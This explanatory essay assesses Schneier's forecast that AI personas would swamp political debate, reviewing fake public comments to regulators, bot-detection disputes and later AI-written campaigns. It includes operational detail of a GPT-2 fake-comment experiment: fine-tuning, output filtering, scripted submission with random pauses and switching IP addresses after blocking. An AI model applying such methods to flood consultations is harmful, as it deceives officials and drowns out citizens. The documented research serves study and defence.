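# Political bots of 2016–2019 and the forecast that AI personas would flood public debate

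## What Schneier argued in 2020

A political bot is an account or program that posts or submits political material automatically. Bots became a public worry after the British referendum on leaving the European Union and the US presidential election, both in 2016. Samuel Woolley, in *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, puts the peak of public awareness in the spring of 2017, when former US officials testified to Congress about Russian methods online. On 7 January 2020, as another presidential campaign began, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in The Atlantic that those bots were only a crude beginning. Software could now write passable prose, and Schneier thought it would soon supply the words for millions of fake people, who would drown out real political discussion online.

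Schneier came to the subject from computer security. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of a later book of his, describes him as a leading figure in cryptography for several decades who has written more than a dozen books and testified before Congress. In 2020 he was a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which listed his essay as *The Future of Politics Is Robots Shouting at One Another*. His own site lists it as *Bots Are Destroying Political Discourse As We Know It*. The essay reads like a threat assessment, with more about what an attacker could do, what it would cost and whether the defences would hold than about whether any voter would change their mind.

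### The terms, and the technology of 2019

People used the word "bot" loosely. Around the start of 2020, the blog Tiny Subversions complained that it had become a general insult in political talk while its meaning stayed unclear. California's legislature had tried to be precise. Its law covers automated accounts whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person, according to National Law Review's *California's BOT Disclosure Law, SB 1001, Now In Effect* (2019). In the wider sense, a bot can also be a program that files forms on a government website. It doesn't need AI, so a script that repeats one slogan ten thousand times is also a bot.

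An AI persona is a fake person with a name, a biography and a posting history, whose words come from a language model (an AI system that is trained on text and writes new text on request). False accounts that an employee runs by hand are neither bots nor AI personas. A bot may file form letters under stolen names, but that doesn't involve an AI persona. Much of the dispute over Schneier's precedents is about which of these they involved.

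Some of his examples concern public comments on US federal rules. When an agency wants to make or repeal a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone for a set period, and has to consider the relevant points before it settles the final text. Comments aren't counted as votes, so one letter with a good factual or legal point can matter more than a million copies of a slogan, although campaigners often quote the totals. Most people now comment through a web form, which keeps the procedure open but also makes it easy to submit fake comments in bulk.

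The text generator that made headlines in 2019 was GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. War on the Rocks, a site on defence and foreign policy, reported that the developers trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text gathered from web links, after which it could continue any opening a user typed in, such as the first line of Orwell's *1984*. OpenAI called the full version too dangerous to release and put out a weaker one. It also admitted to needing a few tries to get a good sample, so somebody still had to pick out the usable output, which is a real constraint for anyone planning to run a million accounts.

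### The argument

Schneier began with two trends that had developed separately.

The first was machine-written text. Schneier judged it "good enough to fool most people most of the time" and pointed to automated sports and finance stories, customer-service chat, op-eds, and "pink-slime" sites, which pass off propaganda as local news. He thought that perhaps half of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017 were fake. Those fakes were crude, but a Harvard student, Max Weiss, had since got machine-written comments past Medicaid officials. Few of these examples involve conversations about politics, so they don't fully support his claim about fooling most people.

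The second trend was the social-media bot. Schneier cited estimates that bots wrote about a fifth of tweets on the 2016 US election and a third of those on Brexit, and an Oxford Internet Institute report that found propaganda bots in 50 countries. Most of these bots were simple. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, for example, a quarter of a million tweets repeated the same sentence expressing trust in the Saudi crown prince. But some operators had begun to give their bots fake names, biographies and photographs, and to have them post only occasionally. Researchers could still identify these bots by their posting patterns, but Schneier expected that method to stop working.

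The fake comments were written in full sentences but had no lasting persona behind them, while the bots had accounts with histories but posted almost nothing of substance. A text generator running such an account creates a persona that joins a group, chats about the group's interests and occasionally posts about politics, without the repetition and mechanical timing that usually give bots away.

For Schneier, the main lesson of 2016 was how cheap it had been to misinform people, and he expected technology to make it cheaper. He also observed that many bots with a few followers each are harder to find than a few bots with many, which gives operators good reason to run large numbers of obscure personas. He wrote that these personas would exist "in the millions", work around the clock and send billions of messages. He argued that democracy needs information and agency, and that artificial personas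 can deprive people of both.

Five of his predictions are definite enough to test:

- (a) AI personas will write personalised letters to newspapers and elected officials, and will submit individual comments on proposed rules.
- (b) They will last, with identities that seem real "even to someone scrutinizing them".
- (c) Foreign governments, domestic groups and candidates will all use them. ("Most likely, it'll be everybody.")
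- (d) Their volume will drown out actual debate wherever the internet has commentary, social media being only one such place.
- (e) Detection will fall behind disguise.

He gave no date beyond "soon". A few well-documented cases would do much to confirm (a) and (c). Prediction (d) is a much stronger claim because it concerns proportions, and Schneier came close to giving a number when he described a future debate that is "mostly bots arguing with other bots". Prediction (e) makes (d) hard to check. If detection really fails, nobody can count the personas, and a lack of visible ones is consistent with either a flood of undetectable personas or no flood at all. Leaked documents, court cases, the records of AI companies and platforms, and experiments in which the researchers planted the fakes themselves are therefore better evidence, because they don't depend on spotting fakes from the outside.

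### Hedges and remedies

Schneier was more cautious about the effects of bots than about their volume. He said that their effectiveness is difficult to measure, and that the best analyses indicated they had not affected the result of the 2016 US election. He thought they more likely distorted people's sense of what the public believes and their faith in reasoned debate. He allowed that personas might never tilt an argument to one side, but said they could still drown it out. His last sentence fits poorly with this caution, because he said he did not know what the noise would do to democracy and then called the effect both "pernicious" and "inevitable".

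He thought none of the defences he considered was adequate. Disclosure rules, which make a bot identify itself, would bind only legitimate campaigns, such as advertising. (He cited a "proposed" Californian law, but the text in Justia's *2019 California Code* shows that it had been operative since 1 July 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so its wording does not seem to cover fake comments to an agency.) Platforms could verify that a real person stands behind each account, but fraudsters already opened accounts in real people's names, and anonymity protects speakers from disadvantaged groups. No system then available both protected privacy and scaled to billions of users. Judging by the contest over deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people's faces or voices, he thought disguise would stay ahead of detection.

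That left a nontechnical remedy. People would have to recognise the limits of online political conversation and go back to talking face to face, where they know the other person is human. Schneier conceded that this seemed "completely unrealistic" at the time.

### What the forecast assumes

The three assumptions below are a reconstruction, because Schneier did not lay out his inference from precedent to forecast as a set of premises.

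Schneier's forecast assumes that the early cases were both large and automated. If marketing firms with bought or stolen lists of names produced most of the fake comments, or if the Twitter estimates counted enthusiastic humans as bots, then the trend he was extending started lower than he thought, and some of his examples belong to a different phenomenon.

He also assumed that poor text was what held the early campaigns back. He dwelt on templates and slogans, and if bad writing was indeed the bottleneck, a good language model removes it and the flood should follow quickly. But a campaign on social media also needs accounts that the platform doesn't delete, and some reason for anyone to look at them. Where those are the scarce things, better prose changes much less. (The FCC fakes cut the other way. Their crudeness did not keep them out of the official record.)

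Finally, the forecast holds only if the volume of fake messages displaces human speech. This is plausible for an agency's inbox, where staff must deal with whatever arrives and each fake takes up some of their time. It is less obvious on a social network, where software selects a small number of posts for each user. Even a million fake posts would not drown out human speech if the software showed them to nobody, unless they also skewed its measure of what is popular.

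The forecast depends more on the third of these assumptions than on the first. It could come true even if the first is wrong, because cheap, fluent text could bring a flood even if there had never been one before. Without the third, personas could exist in the millions and human debate would continue despite them.

### Susskind's earlier version

The lawyer Jamie Susskind had made much the same case in *Chatbots Are a Danger to Democracy*, published in The New York Times on 4 December 2018. He used the same estimates of a fifth and a third and the same Saudi tweets, and added an estimate that bots had started 60 percent of online chatter about a caravan of Central American migrants. He acknowledged that the technology was poor, giving the example of Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot that replied to a question about the midterm elections that it had never heard of midterms. Schneier recommended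 the piece that month in *Security Risks of Chatbots* (2018). When he later put his own essay on his blog as *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse*, he added a note that Susskind had written a similar one. Since the two drew on the same few figures, their agreement is not independent support for the forecast.

Schneier and Susskind disagreed about remedies. Susskind wanted strict rules for bots, including a cap coded into the platforms on how often a bot may post, and "moderator-bots" that would challenge dubious claims within seconds. Such a cap works only if the platform can tell which accounts are bots, and Schneier expected platforms to lose that ability.

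### How Schneier's view has changed since

In May 2021 New York's attorney general published an investigation of the FCC comments, and Schneier returned to the subject with the political scientist Henry Farrell. In *'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns Are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier (2021) argued that investigators had caught the fakes because they were crude, and again warned that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, would write comments that each had their own style and examples. Their main fear was now that officials might stop believing any public comment, which would strengthen the lobbyists who can prove who they are.

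The fake comments were astroturfing, which means making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The sociologist Edward Walker described astroturfing as a decades-old business in *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality* (2021). Farrell and Schneier also proposed more practical remedies than before, including criminal penalties for firms that fabricate citizens' voices and liability for the companies that hire them. They were less hopeful about filters, and warned in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes that any filter would let some fake comments through, block some real ones, or do both.

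After the release of ChatGPT, Schneier shifted his focus from the number of messages to their targeting. In the essay *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* (2023), he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that automated lobbying was the greater threat. A system that understood political networks could identify the legislator with the most leverage over a bill and write only to that person, so it would not need to send messages in bulk.

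An October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security bears directly on the second assumption. Schneier still expected personas that live an ordinary fake life online and occasionally say something political. He now called them "persona bots", a term he credited to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, and thought each would have negligible influence alone but much more in the thousands or millions. But he wrote that generating content was the easy part of a disinformation campaign and that "the hard part is distribution". A propagandist needs fake accounts to post from and others to boost the material, and companies like Meta had become much better at removing them. Although he expected new tools to ease distribution too, this was a considerable concession, because in 2020 he had mainly emphasized the quality of the text.

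A year later, Schneier and Sanders assessed AI's role in elections in *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (2024). They found that the feared "death of truth" had not arrived, or at least that AI had not caused it, and that it was unclear whether any of the year's AI fakes had a real effect. Most of their examples were fake audio, images and video of public figures. They wrote little about persona networks or comments to agencies, so it is hard to read the essay as a retraction of the 2020 forecast.

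Schneier's larger revision was to his view of machine-written political text, which in 2020 he had contrasted with "actual" human speech. By October 2025 he was arguing in AI Frontiers that an AI that learns a citizen's views and speaks for them could make government more responsive, provided it does not erode people's democratic instincts. In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (2026), Schneier and Sanders wrote that newspapers are "inundated" with AI-written letters and lawmakers with AI-written comments from constituents, which sounds much like predictions (a) and (d). They gave no figures for either claim. They also held to prediction (e), doubting that any editor or software could keep telling human writing from machine writing.

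They no longer assumed that the senders were fake. The rich have always been able to hire writers, and they think it is good if everyone else can now have the same help. In their view, it is wrong for a lobbyist to write many letters and pass them off as the opinions of many individuals. This makes the forecast harder to score, because AI-written letters can come from real people, so counting the letters no longer shows how many senders are fake.

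Schneier's 2026 writing is mostly about the companies that build AI rather than the personas. In July, he and Sanders wrote in the Guardian that the concentration of wealth and power in those companies is society's greatest risk (Schneier on Security, *Essays*, 2026). On 30 November, in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) wrote that AI can strengthen or diminish human agency, depending mostly on the economic system around it. He proposed liability for AI companies, the break-up of technology monopolies and publicly built AI, and did not mention fake personas.

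## Fake comments to government, from 2017 to 2026

### The FCC comments of 2017

Schneier's largest and best-documented precedent is the fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017 about its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. As Arbel explained in *New York Attorney General* (2021), these rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster speeds. In May 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation that found 18 million of the 22 million comments, or 82 percent, were fake. Schneier had guessed that perhaps half were.

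Nearly half of the fake comments came from an industry campaign, not the kind of operation that the word "bot" suggests. According to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021), a news summary for accountants, investigators traced 8.5 million comments to a campaign by Broadband for America, an industry group that spent $4.2 million on it. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reprinted a quotation that James's office took from an internal planning document, which gave the purpose as "cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's details and consent, often in exchange for prizes or offers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported that these firms made up the comments and put real people's names to them. James's opening example, reproduced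 in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, is a letter supporting repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

James's office traced about 7.7 million more comments to one college student who wanted to keep the rules. The student used software to submit the comments under invented names, which does fit the usual picture of a bot.

Before the investigation, analysts working only from the comments were partly wrong about who had sent the fakes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss gave totals of five million comments for net neutrality and 17 million for repeal, and blamed the fakes on campaigns for repeal. The student alone had sent more than five million fake comments for net neutrality. Analysts could tell from the text that comments were copies, but they could learn much less from it about who had sent them.

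The industry campaign cost about 49 cents per fake comment ($4.2 million divided by 8.5 million). Very little of that can have gone on writing. Schneier had noted that 1.3 million of the comments came from one template with some words swapped. Jeff Kao, whose analysis Weiss drew on, had found lists of interchangeable phrases in that template. In Weiss's illustration, one sentence has eight parts with three options for each, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Two such sentences give about 43 million combinations, more than the total number of comments the FCC received. The sponsors were paying for names and for consent that was supposed to be real. The student didn't need to buy names or consent because the names were made up.

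So poor text didn't limit the number of fake comments in 2017, even if it helped get them caught. A language model would have helped the forgers avoid discovery afterwards, which bears on Schneier's prediction about detection. It's much less clear that a model would have helped them send more comments.

### A test with a language model

The Medicaid comments that Schneier mentioned came from an experiment in which Weiss tested whether a federal website would accept machine-written comments in bulk and whether readers could pick them out. The comments addressed a request from Idaho, open for comment in October 2019, to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

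Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2 and trained it further on 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar requests from 17 other states, after changing the place names to Idaho ones. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and had a script on an old laptop paste them into the web form one at a time with random pauses. The site accepted all 1,001. After 897 it stopped loading from the laptop's internet address, and the script carried on through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. In four days Weiss had supplied 55 percent of the 1,810 comments on the proposal. (Weiss then gave the agency a list of the fakes and withdrew them.)

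For the second question, Weiss recruited readers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the 108 who could already tell obvious machine text from ordinary comments. They classified 49.63 percent of comments correctly, about the same as chance. They recognised two-thirds of the human comments as human but only 31 percent of the fakes as fake, so they usually assumed that a person had written the comment.

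This was a good demonstration that prediction (a) was feasible with 2019 technology. The model invented commenters, including a social worker with over 35 years' experience in Idaho. The paper's full title says the fakes "cannot be distinguished", which is more than the test showed. Weiss had discarded half of the model's output, but thought software could do that filtering too. The readers spent 13.5 seconds on each comment and saw them one at a time, whereas an official could look at all thousand together with their times and addresses.

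The form was also easy to automate. The script only had to fill in one text box and press a button, so Weiss didn't need names, which the broadband campaign had spent its money on. Weiss put the cost at under $100, or less than ten cents a comment, excluding the reader survey.

### The British vaping consultation

Four years later, about a year after ChatGPT's release, somebody attacked a much larger consultation without writing any text. From October to December 2023, the British government asked the public about phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes, including disposable ones. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), officials received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 (76 percent) as the work of bots.

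Data submitted through the online form revealed the bots. A person filling in the form by hand can follow only certain routes through the questions, and the discarded responses contained data that didn't fit any of them. Many of the responses were also duplicates, sent at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained a summary of the discarded responses through a freedom-of-information request and published their analysis in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 90,833 of the fake responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, 81.3 percent would have opposed the restrictions. Of the responses they kept, 79.6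 percent were in favour, and the government went ahead with the ban.

The published evidence doesn't support the press's description of this as an AI attack. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, attributed the responses to AI bots, and the Guardian described the episode as probably the first coordinated attempt to derail health policymaking with AI. But all the flagged responses consisted of ticked boxes. The form had 27 free-text boxes, with room for 300 words in each, all of which the bots left empty. An ordinary script can do this, and could have done it in 2016. Maani and Gilmore wrote about bots without stating what technology lay behind them, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) doesn't use the term AI either. The sender may have used a chatbot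 to write the script, but nobody has produced evidence of this, and such a script would still not be an AI persona.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the official count, because the health department did not disclose its detection methods and withheld the metadata. They also could not say who was responsible, though they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign. If the count is wrong, it is more likely too low than too high. Officials caught the responses that broke the form's logic, but responses from a more careful bot that answered the questions in order and used scattered addresses would be among the 27,921 they treated as genuine. Maani told the Guardian that future campaigns may be harder to catch.

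### Messages from real names

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had received more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules, when an agenda item usually draws fewer than ten. Unlike officials in the British case, who had server records, the district had mainly emails with names on them.

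The Los Angeles Times found that the messages had come through CiviClick, a Washington firm that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the firm. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. GovTech republished the newspaper's article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. That headline is firmer than the article itself, in which the reporters acknowledge that it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI to write these messages but confirmed that the firm offers clients AI tools for personalising letters. Clevinger says the firm contacted over half a million people from its database, which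 would mean that about 4% of them sent a message.

Whether those people knew about the messages matters more than who or what wrote them. Staff at the district contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. The three denials show that something went wrong, but five replies are too few to show how often. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and people who answer such a query are unlikely to be a random sample. The district drew no conclusion about the batch as a whole.

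Several messages also came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named in them had not sent them. Environmental groups have asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, but neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

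Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. That is possible, since one changed vote would have made it a tie, but the board was also under a lot of other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and a court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. Klink counted nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about cost.

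A European case from 2026 comes much closer to what Schneier predicted. The European Commission asked for views on stricter tobacco rules and received more than 80,000 responses, in a process that usually attracts fewer than a thousand. The Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS ran some 65,000 of them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. As Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, reported, it classed 35 percent as AI-written, and 71 percent of those from the Netherlands. (DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* gives about 30 percent overall. The higher figure agrees with the count of 22,500 texts in Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026).)

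Much of this text came from a tool that the tobacco company Philip Morris had promoted through posters in tobacco shops. A customer scanned a code, answered a few multiple-choice questions and received a first-person letter to send to the Commission. Génération Sans Tabac, an anti-smoking group, notes that only one of the eleven "important aspects" the tool offered favoured stricter rules. At least 50 of the letters also argued against regulation on points their senders had never ticked. Philip Morris replied that users could edit the whole letter and decided for themselves whether to send it.

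The campaign produced machine-written comments on a large scale, as in prediction (a), and it looks a good deal like astroturfing. But the reports describe real customers who pressed the button, so these were not AI personas. The company got its volume by finding people willing to lend their names, and the language model wrote the comments for them. Schneier and Sanders would presumably object to the loaded menu and the arguments that nobody had chosen, not to the use of AI as such.

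### How much is machine-written

Cases like these come to light because they are unusual, so they give no idea of the normal level. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* is one of the few attempts to measure it. The institute's researchers, Scott Wallsten and Nathaniel Lovin, put all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram. It classed 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. (They had the AI model Claude write up the result, and admitted to enjoying the irony.)

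In one filing, from the satellite company Embratel, the sections on the company's own position scored as human, while more routine passages on technical rules scored as probably machine-written. That pattern suggests lawyers used a drafting aid.

The result is reassuring only about dockets (the files of documents on proposed rules) like these two, which concerned telephone networks and satellite licensing. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and neither docket attracted a mass campaign, where one would expect to find fakes. A detector can also miss AI text, or flag text that a person wrote and then polished with AI.

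Comparing what comments ask for is another way to look for machine text. *DOCKET* (2026) had a language model write comments for 558 US dockets and compared them with the real ones. Of the model's claims, 86 percent proposed changes to the rule, compared with 44 percent of real commenters' claims, and only 5 percent opposed the rule outright, compared with 30 percent. Most of the model's arguments were about procedure (60 percent, compared with 16 percent for real commenters), and less than 1 percent drew on personal experience. If many people had a model write their comments, agencies would receive fewer outright objections and very little about commenters' own experiences.

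I expect this signature to be a weak way to catch fakes, because the model had no instructions from a campaign. Anyone who wants opposing comments can ask for them, and Weiss's much smaller model wrote plenty of accounts of personal experience after training on real comments.

For some time, there was an even simpler way to fake public interest on regulations.gov, where most US federal agencies collect comments. When someone attached a file to a comment, the form asked how many people it represented. The user could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a land-management docket, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but Marcum and Haddad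 put the true figure at about 164,000.

The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026 but left the old totals in place. A maintenance order for one aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, most counts matched. Where the loophole worked, it gave a campaigner a large number to quote, which is usually the purpose of a million fake comments, without the need for bots, stolen names or written text.

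### Remedies and their costs

So far, the penalties have fallen on middlemen. James secured $4.4 million from three lead generators, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. That is slightly more than the whole industry campaign had cost. The broadband companies paid nothing because investigators found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud. This gives sponsors little reason to ask how their contractors get results. Farrell and Schneier's proposal to make the hiring company liable would change that. Weiss opposed criminal penalties for bot submissions, arguing that determined offenders on anonymous sites run almost no risk of being caught, while researchers who expose the weakness would be easy to prosecute.

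Weiss preferred technical barriers but acknowledged their drawbacks. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, slows scripts down, but it also obstructs inexperienced users and people with certain disabilities, and people find workarounds for each new version. Blocking an internet address that sends too many comments can shut out an advocacy group whose members share an office, and blocking foreign addresses can shut out soldiers stationed abroad. A code sent to the commenter's phone or email is harder to get around and leaves a trail for investigators, but it prevents anonymous comments unless the agency accepts them separately and labels them.

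These barriers would have hindered Weiss's script and the British bots, but not the Philip Morris letters, since a person willing to send a letter can also solve a puzzle.

Agencies can instead sort the comments after they arrive. The British officials did this without adding any obstacle for genuine respondents, but it worked because the bots were careless. Checking with the supposed senders, as the South Coast staff tried to do, is more direct, but 167 of the 172 people didn't answer. The district is now considering a secure portal for comments. The US Environmental Protection Agency often posts one representative letter for thousands of identical ones, which reduces the reward for sending many copies. However, this treats a form letter signed by a real citizen the same way as a forged one.

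Judging comments by style would be worse for such people. In Weiss's survey, one of the real comments that readers most often mistook for a bot's began with "[Insert Comment Here]", evidently because the sender had forgotten to delete that line from a campaign's template. A large number of responses can also raise suspicion. After 18,480 people responded to an EU consultation on tobacco and vape taxes, the writer Rutger Bregman called the opponents "corporate sock puppets". A columnist in The Critic answered that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and that an EU consultation on daylight saving time had drawn 4.6 million responses in 2018 without a conspiracy.

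DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reported that the Dutch advertising watchdog had reprimanded the company over its campaign, but only for breaking the national ban on tobacco advertising. The Commission has said that it will take AI campaigns into account when it weighs the responses. This will reduce the weight given to everyone who used the tool, including smokers who sincerely held the views they submitted.

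## Bot accounts on social media, from 2016 to 2026

### Where the fifth and the third came from

Schneier's other main precedent was Twitter. He attributed to bots a fifth of the tweets on the 2016 US election and a third of those on Brexit. The two figures come from different research teams that used quite different methods, and only the first is an estimate of bot activity.

For the American figure, Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016. They searched for 23 hashtags and keywords about the candidates and the debates. Twitter's limits on data requests prevented them from testing every account, so they ran the 50,000 most active ones through BotOrNot, a bot detector that estimates from an account's behaviour and profile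 whether it is automated. They counted the 7,183 accounts that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as likely bots. These accounts had posted 2.3 million of the tweets.

Those tweets make up only about 11 percent of the collection. Bessi and Ferrara estimated 19 percent, or 3.8 million tweets, by assuming that the proportions they found in the 50,000 busiest accounts held for all the others. That is a large assumption, because the busiest 2 percent of accounts are unlikely to be typical, and heavy posting is one of the signs the detector uses to identify bots. The 11 percent figure also depends on the detector's accuracy.

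The problem with the Brexit figure is simpler, since it measures very heavy posting by a few accounts, whether or not they were bots. For *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, Howard and Kollanyi (2016) gathered more than 1.5 million tweets from 313,832 accounts between 5 and 12 June 2016, again by hashtag. They found that fewer than 2,000 accounts had tweeted about the referendum 100 times or more that week, and that these accounts produced 32 percent of the traffic, the "third" that Schneier and Susskind both repeated. Howard and Kollanyi wrote that not all of these users "or even the majority of them are bots", although they thought people would struggle to keep up that pace without some automation.

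Howard and Kollanyi had a separate category for "heavy automation", which covered accounts that posted at least 50 times a day and accounted for 14 percent of tweets. This category is also based on pace, and they allowed that an extremely active person might qualify. Accounts that openly identified themselves as bots sent 1,531 tweets, or about 0.1 percent. Some of the automation was real, since they judged seven of the ten busiest accounts almost certain to be bots. Those ten mostly retweeted other people, which is very different from posing as a person and arguing.

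### How a detector works, and why its errors matter

BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, became the most popular bot detector in social science. It estimates how closely an account resembles known bots from more than a thousand features, including the account's age, how often it posts, whom it is connected to and the kind of language it uses (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). The developers first train the software on thousands of accounts already labelled "bot" or "human", and it learns which combinations of features separate the two. It then gives each new account a score, and the researcher has to decide how high a score makes an account a bot.

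Every such detector misses some bots and mislabels some real people as bots (false positives). False positives distort a bot count more than one might expect, because people usually far outnumber bots.

Take an invented example of 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots. The detector catches 80 percent of the bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of the people, so it flags

- 0.8 × 50 = 40 bots, and
- 0.1 × 950 = 95 people.

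Only 40 (30 percent) of the 135 flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who treated every flagged account as a bot would report that bots made up 13.5 percent of accounts, when the true figure is 5 percent. If there were no bots, the same researcher would still report 10 percent.

One can correct for this with the two error rates. If *f* is the flagged share, *s* the share of bots caught and *q* the share of people wrongly flagged, the true share of bots is (*f* − *q*)/(*s* − *q*), which here gives (0.135 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.05. But the error rates change from one group of accounts to another, so the rates from a developer's own tests may not apply to other groups, such as people arguing about an election.

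*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) showed that Botometer can have a high false-positive rate. In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil ran the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter through Botometer, using the same 0.5 threshold as Bessi and Ferrara, and it labelled 47 percent of them as bots. A year later, it labelled 0.4 percent as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that Botometer's developers had meanwhile added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans.

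None of this gives the false-positive rate for the 2016 election tweets, which were analyzed with an earlier version of the detector. But Bessi and Ferrara flagged about 14 percent of the accounts they tested as bots, and a false-positive rate of 14 percent would have produced that result even if none of the accounts were bots.

### The dispute over the estimates

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts that others had already labelled or that were plainly bots or politicians. They scored the accounts every day for three months in 2019, then estimated the detector's errors in a population with 15 percent bots. At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German parties had used, 41 percent of the flagged accounts were people, and the detector missed about 80 percent of the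 bots. When the humans in the test were German politicians, people made up 76 percent of the flagged accounts. In one set of bots, 27 percent crossed the threshold during the three months, so a study's result could depend on the day it was run.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study of German parties that had classed 9.9 percent of the parties' followers as bots in 2017. Using the same threshold in 2019, they classed 51.8 percent as bots. They then inspected 109 of these accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once.

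Gallwitz and Kreil also checked 121 accounts from a study of vaccine tweets whose researchers had shared their data. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors and public health experts. The other five were harmless; one was a Dutch feed of research jobs. They concluded that nobody had yet produced a credible example of a malicious social bot, meaning an automated account that poses as a person to manipulate opinion.

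This is strong evidence that many published counts were far too high, but weaker evidence that there were no malicious bots. Eleven more accounts in the vaccine sample had disappeared before Gallwitz and Kreil could look at them, and these would include any bots Twitter had removed. Looking for traces of automation also can't rule out personas that leave none, the kind Schneier was worried about.

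Press coverage made the bot figures less reliable. In *The bot scare*, an essay written in mid-2018, Kazemi (2019) traced many news stories about Russian bots to Hamilton 68, a website that followed 600 Twitter accounts. Its communications director said bots were only a small part of what it monitored. An Oregon newspaper reported that 63 percent of the governor's Twitter followers were fake, and Portland's mayor cited the article in a letter asking for a federal investigation. Kazemi found that, by the same standard, 42 percent of the newspaper's own followers were fake.

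Two of Botometer's builders, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, were among those who replied to the critics. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, revised July 2025), Cresci, Yang and colleagues argue that politicians' accounts are a poor test because staff often run them. They define a bot as any account that is at least partly automated, and say it is unfair to score a detector against a narrower definition. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their criteria within one study and of condemning a whole field after examining one detector. Many newer detectors compare groups of accounts to find ones that act together, instead of scoring accounts one at a time.

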